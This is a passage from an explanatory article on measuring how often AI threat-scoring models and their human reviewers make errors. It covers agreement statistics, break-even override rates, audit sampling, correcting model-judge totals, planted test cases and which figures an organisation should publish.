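For threats, PABAK can be a worse measure than kappa. If a model and a person each flag ten of 1,000 messages, but never the same one, they agree on 980 messages, or 98%. PABAK is then 0.96, which looks excellent. Kappa is −0.01, which more fairly describes two raters who never agree on a threat. However, kappa is unstable here, since a single message flagged by both would raise it by about 0.1. A company should publish the four counts behind these statistics: messages flagged by both, only by the model, only by the person, and by neither.

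### When review adds more errors than it removes

For yes-or-no scores, the effect of review depends on the model's error rate *e*, the reviewers' catch rate *c* and their wrongful override rate *w*. Reviewers leave a share *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases wrong and turn a further share (1 − *e*)*w* from right to wrong.

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Review reduces errors only if this is less than *e*, which means:

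*w* < *ec* / (1 − *e*)

The table follows 10,000 cases through review when the model is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of its errors.

| | Wrongful override rate of 2% | Wrongful override rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores from the model | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong scores that reviewers correct | 300 | 300 |
| Correct scores that reviewers spoil | 190 | 380 |
| Wrong scores after review | 390 (3.9%) | 580 (5.8%) |

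The break-even point is a wrongful override rate of about 3.2%. It is low because the model gives 19 correct scores for each wrong one, so reviewers have far more chances to make a correct score wrong than to fix a wrong one.

A better model lowers the break-even point further. If the model's error rate falls to 1% and the reviewers still catch 60% of errors, they can spoil at most 0.6% of the correct scores without raising the error rate. If they kept spoiling 2%, they would raise it from 1% to 2.4%. They might override less often as the model improves, but the company would have to measure this again.

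In Shi and colleagues' study, the panels that saw Sonnet's suggestions probably introduced more errors than they corrected. They corrected only about a fifth of Sonnet's errors, so getting more than about 11% of its correct items wrong would make them less accurate than Sonnet alone. Their overall accuracy implies that they got about 16% of those items wrong, assuming they judged the same mix of items.

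The formula counts a missed threat and a false alarm as equally bad. If most of the 300 corrections in the table fix missed threats, and the 380 new errors are false alarms that a colleague can clear in a minute, review would be worthwhile even though it increases the number of errors. On a scale with several levels, a reviewer can also replace one wrong score with another, so only changes to the right score should count as catches.

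Measuring these rates takes many cases. At an error rate of 5%, an audit of 500 cases would contain about 25 wrong scores. If reviewers corrected 15 of them but made 10 correct scores wrong, the net gain of five could easily be due to chance. A company would need a few thousand cases to show that reviewers like those in the table's first column help.

### Searching the unflagged cases

An audit of reviewed cases can't find threats that the model never sent to a reviewer. For that, someone has to read unflagged cases.

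Suppose a company has 10,000 unflagged cases, and someone reads a random 300 without finding a threat. If 1% of the cases were threats, a random sample of 300 would contain none only about 5% of the time. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, which still allows for up to about 100 missed threats.

*SemReuse* (2026), a paper about reusing the results of database searches, gives a general formula for the size of such a sample:

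sample size = ln(accepted risk of being wrong) / ln(1 − highest acceptable error rate)

For a 5% risk and a 1% error rate, this gives a sample of 299 cases. The required sample hardly depends on the size of the pool, so checking a large pool takes little extra work. But a limit of 1% allows about 10,000 missed threats in a pool of a million.

Random reading takes far too long to find very rare threats, such as the five among about 999,000 unflagged conversations in the earlier example. If someone reads a random share *x* of the conversations, the chance of missing all five is about (1 − *x*)⁵. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the company would need to read about 45% of the conversations, which would take about 7,500 hours at one minute each.

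Even Meta, with its huge volume of content, faces this limit. According to Meta's *prevalence metric* page, the company checks a sample of views to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. It usually gives a range, such as 18 to 20 out of every 10,000 views, but for the rarest violations it can give only an upper bound.

These calculations assume that auditors would recognise any threat they read. If auditors recognise only 70% of threats, the upper limit after 300 clean cases rises from 1% to about 1.4%. Auditors could well miss that many, because people tend to overlook targets they rarely see.

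### Sampling where errors are likely

Auditors can find more missed threats by reading more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged conversations have such scores and contain four of the five missed threats. Reading about 10,500 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missed threat, compared with 450,000 for a purely random sample.

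This works only if missed threats cluster near the threshold. If the model gave all five a very low score, as Mixtral did with some people at high risk of suicide, the company would read 10,500 conversations and find none of them. It might then wrongly conclude that the model misses very little. The audit therefore has to give every case a known, nonzero chance of selection.

It can then estimate the total by giving more weight to missed threats found in groups it sampled lightly. If it reads half of the conversations near the threshold, each missed threat it finds there counts as two. If it reads one in 1,000 of the rest, each one it finds there counts as 1,000. The method is right on average, but any one estimate can be far off. For example, if the true number is five, finding a single missed threat among the rest could raise the estimate from about four to about 1,000.

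*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily audit of this kind at Pinterest. The audit is more likely to select items with more views or higher risk scores from the company's other safety models. A language model labels the sampled items, and people check some of its labels. Over a year, the share of violations in the samples for three policy areas was 6 to 11 times the share in samples weighted only by views.

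In a simulation, moderate weighting by risk score narrowed the estimates' margin of error by about 46%. Very strong weighting made the margin 2.9 times as wide as moderate weighting did, because a few unlikely finds dominated the estimates.

One safeguard is to divide the cases into groups and then weight the sample within each group. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested this on six datasets in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026). On images of handwritten digits, where the model was wrong about 1% of the time, the combined method had about a ninth of the squared error of random sampling when both used 100 labels. On breast-cancer data, the combined method did better than random sampling, but weighting alone did not. On two other datasets, weighting alone did at least as well as the combined method in some tests, so grouping doesn't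 always help.

A model's stated confidence can also define the groups, even if it is unreliable. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions. With 200 human labels, the typical error of the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points when larger groups got more labels and 4.56 points when all groups got the same number. A plain random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so most of the improvement from 4.56 to 2.46 came from avoiding equal allocation.

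### Correcting a model's totals

Human labels can also correct a count made by a model. Suppose a model flags 12% of messages as threats. Its sensitivity, the share of real threats it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of harmless messages it leaves unflagged, is 95%. Some of the 12% are false alarms, and some real threats are missing from it. A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests corrects for both:

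true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 ≈ 9.3%

Working backward confirms the result. Of 10,000 messages, about 933 would be threats, and the model would flag about 747 of them. It would also flag about 453 of the 9,067 harmless messages, for a total of 1,200. The formula corrects only the total, so the company still doesn't know which of the 1,200 flags are wrong.

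The sensitivity and specificity are estimates from a limited number of human labels, and small errors in them affect the corrected rate. If the specificity were 90% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would be 2.9%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to include this uncertainty in the published margin of error. By its approximate formula, labels for 100 threats and 100 harmless messages would give a margin of about five percentage points either way. Labeling 1,000 harmless messages instead of 100 would reduce the margin to about two points. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot to find out whether the company needs more labels for threats or for harmless messages.

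The correction is unreliable for very rare threats. In the million-conversation example, the model flags about 0.11% of conversations. If the company estimated the false alarm rate at 0.11% instead of the true 0.10%, the formula would give a negative number of threats. People would have to label hundreds of thousands of harmless conversations to measure the false alarm rate precisely enough. Dobi and colleagues therefore concentrate on keeping false alarms low.

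A model judge's sensitivity and specificity can differ between the models it checks, so a company that measures them once and uses them for every model can get misleading results. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology questions. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the formula, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. With such differences, using one correction for both models can make the worse model look clearly better, as happened in one of Fiedler's comparisons.

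A judge's error rates may also change in threat scoring. The judge might recognise errors in English messages but miss them in Tagalog, or do worse after a new model starts writing the assessments. A company that reuses old error rates should first check them on some new cases.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the model's overall rate without dividing by that denominator. People label a random sample of the cases the model has scored, and the company subtracts the model's average error in that sample from its overall rate. Suppose the model flags 121 of 1,000 sampled messages and people find 95 threats. The model has overcounted by 2.6 percentage points, so the company lowers the overall rate from 12% to 9.4%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimate varies less than the Rogan-Gladen estimate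 when there are enough data.

Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan-Gladen because it works even if threats are more common in the labelled sample than in the full set. But it requires the model's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both, and Fiedler's results show that these can vary a lot. If a company can label a fresh random sample of the same traffic, prediction-powered inference is the better choice.

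Using a model as the judge may save little human labour. Choi and colleagues calculated how many human labels a Rogan-Gladen correction needs compared with having people check a random sample. Of 56 pairs of a model and a judge, only six needed fewer human labels on one set of exam questions, and none did on a second set. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it as the judge would have taken about four times as many human labels as a direct check. When most answers are right, a judge can reach high accuracy by accepting nearly everything.

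Rogan-Gladen would not save labels with the model that flags 12% of messages either. It would need about 16% more human labels than a random sample without the model, according to Choi and colleagues' formula. Prediction-powered inference would need about 25% fewer than the random sample, according to Chen and colleagues' formula. Both calculations assume the model can score an unlimited number of messages for free.

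Whichever method a company uses, the people who make the labels must not see the model's scores. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) had a reviewer check 1,000 research papers without seeing the AI's labels or reasons, then used the results to correct its totals for 19,405 papers.

### Planted test cases

A company can also measure reviewers directly by giving them cases whose correct score it already knows. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer notices it.

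Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that threat image projection gives officers regular practice and feedback, which they would otherwise lack because real threats are so rare. It also identifies officers who miss too many threats. At many airports, EU rules require officers who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

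At the European airport in the study, officers found 88% of the projected threats. But 51 officers who rated a sample of the images judged that 34% showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic situation. For example, a gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where nobody would hide it. These problems were much more common in images of loose items in a tray (65%) than in images of bags (8%). If officers learn to look for such flaws, their score will overstate the share of real weapons they would find.

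For threat scores, a company could take old cases with a well-established reference score, change the names and dates, and attach a wrong model score to some of them. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a set of expert-labelled cases that Pinterest uses to test its model labellers, and a similar set could supply test cases for reviewers. The company should also plant cases with correct scores, because otherwise a reviewer who overrides every score would get a perfect catch rate.

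Planting test cases can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when threats are rare, people miss more of them and raise fewer false alarms. Planting threats makes them more common, so reviewers may flag more cases, whether or not they are threats. The catch rate might then fall if the company stopped planting cases.

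That change could itself be a reason to plant cases, but the benefit is uncertain. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports in its full title that screening with planted test cases did not find more cancers than double screening, in which each image is checked twice.

The results also apply only to the kinds of error that the company thought to plant. Reviewers might catch every case in which the model overlooks an explicit threat but miss the subtle errors that their own model makes. The best test cases are therefore real errors found in earlier blind audits. The sample still has to be large enough, because if reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%.

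The software must keep planted cases from leaving the review system. If a reviewer escalates an invented murder plot, nobody should have to phone the police to cancel the alert, because the cancellation may arrive too late, as it did in Baltimore County.

### What 226 checked responses can show

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) shows how much a small human check can and can't support. The paper measures how often 20 models broke ten safety policies. Each model received 250 prompts, and an AI scorer labelled the 5,000 responses safe or unsafe. Contreras removed the 480 responses to 24 prompts that the scorer had judged inconsistently. A human rater who couldn't see the scorer's labels then checked 226 of the remaining 4,520.

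The scorer agreed with the rater on 93% of the responses, and kappa was 0.85. In detecting the 80 unsafe responses, it had a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.89. These figures are consistent with the scorer finding 73 of the 80, missing seven and wrongly flagging nine safe ones.

With 226 cases, the 93% agreement rate has a margin of error of roughly three to four percentage points. This is good evidence that the scorer usually agrees with this rater on this kind of material. The sample is also large enough to roughly correct the overall result. The scorer labelled 26.8% of all responses unsafe, and the Rogan-Gladen formula lowers this to about 24%.

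The sample is too small to measure the scorer's accuracy for each model or policy, because it contains only about 11 responses per model and 23 per policy. Even if the scorer were right about all 11 responses from one model, its error rate for that model could be as high as 24%. The check therefore can't support the ranking of the top five models, whose safety scores are within one percentage point of each other.

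The result has other limitations. Only one person rated the responses, so there is no way to tell how often a second rater would have disagreed. The 480 excluded responses were difficult for the scorer, so its accuracy on all 5,000 was probably lower. Contreras helped develop the scorer and works for the company that offers it.

The sample may not be representative, either. About 35% of the checked responses were unsafe, compared with the 26.8% the scorer found overall, and chance would rarely produce such a large gap. At the lower rate, the scorer's precision would be about 83% instead of 89%.

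The difference would be far greater on ordinary traffic. The scorer wrongly flagged nine of 146 safe responses, or about 6%. At that rate, it would raise more than 60,000 false alarms in a million conversations containing 100 threats. The study also didn't test human review, because the rater never saw a score to accept or override. It measured how well the scorer works, so it gives *e* in the break-even formula but not *c* or *w*.

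### Figures worth publishing

An organisation that claims its reviewers catch errors should publish the counts behind that claim, with missed threats and false alarms shown separately. Suppose a service has independent experts score 4,000 reviewed cases without seeing the earlier scores:

| | Missed threats | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's errors before review | 20 | 180 | 200 |
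| Errors that reviewers corrected | 8 | 112 | 120 |
| New errors that reviewers made | 6 | 70 | 76 |
| Errors left after review | 18 | 138 | 156 |

The totals match the earlier example, with a catch rate of 60%, a wrongful override rate of 2% and an error rate that falls from 5% to 3.9%. But almost all of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. Reviewers found eight missed threats and dismissed six real ones, so the number of missed threats fell only from 20 to 18, a drop that could easily be due to chance. If the service published only the 60% catch rate, readers would probably think its reviewers were good at finding missed threats.

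The organisation should publish a similar result for the cases no reviewer saw, such as "We read a random 3,000 of 190,000 unflagged cases and found no threats, so we probably missed fewer than 190." It should report results from planted cases separately, because reviewers may treat them differently from real ones. For cases it refers to the police or another authority, it should give the known outcomes and say how many are still unknown.

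Readers also need to know who supplied the reference scores, whether those people saw the model's answers, how the organisation chose the sample and which version of the model it tested. Each rate should have a margin of error.

Some of these figures could help attackers. If a service revealed that it misses most threats written in a certain slang, people planning violence might start using that slang. Pinterest keeps its absolute rates for sensitive policies confidential and publishes only relative ones. A service with the same concern could publish the overall table and give the detailed breakdown to an outside auditor, who could confirm that the published totals match the breakdown.
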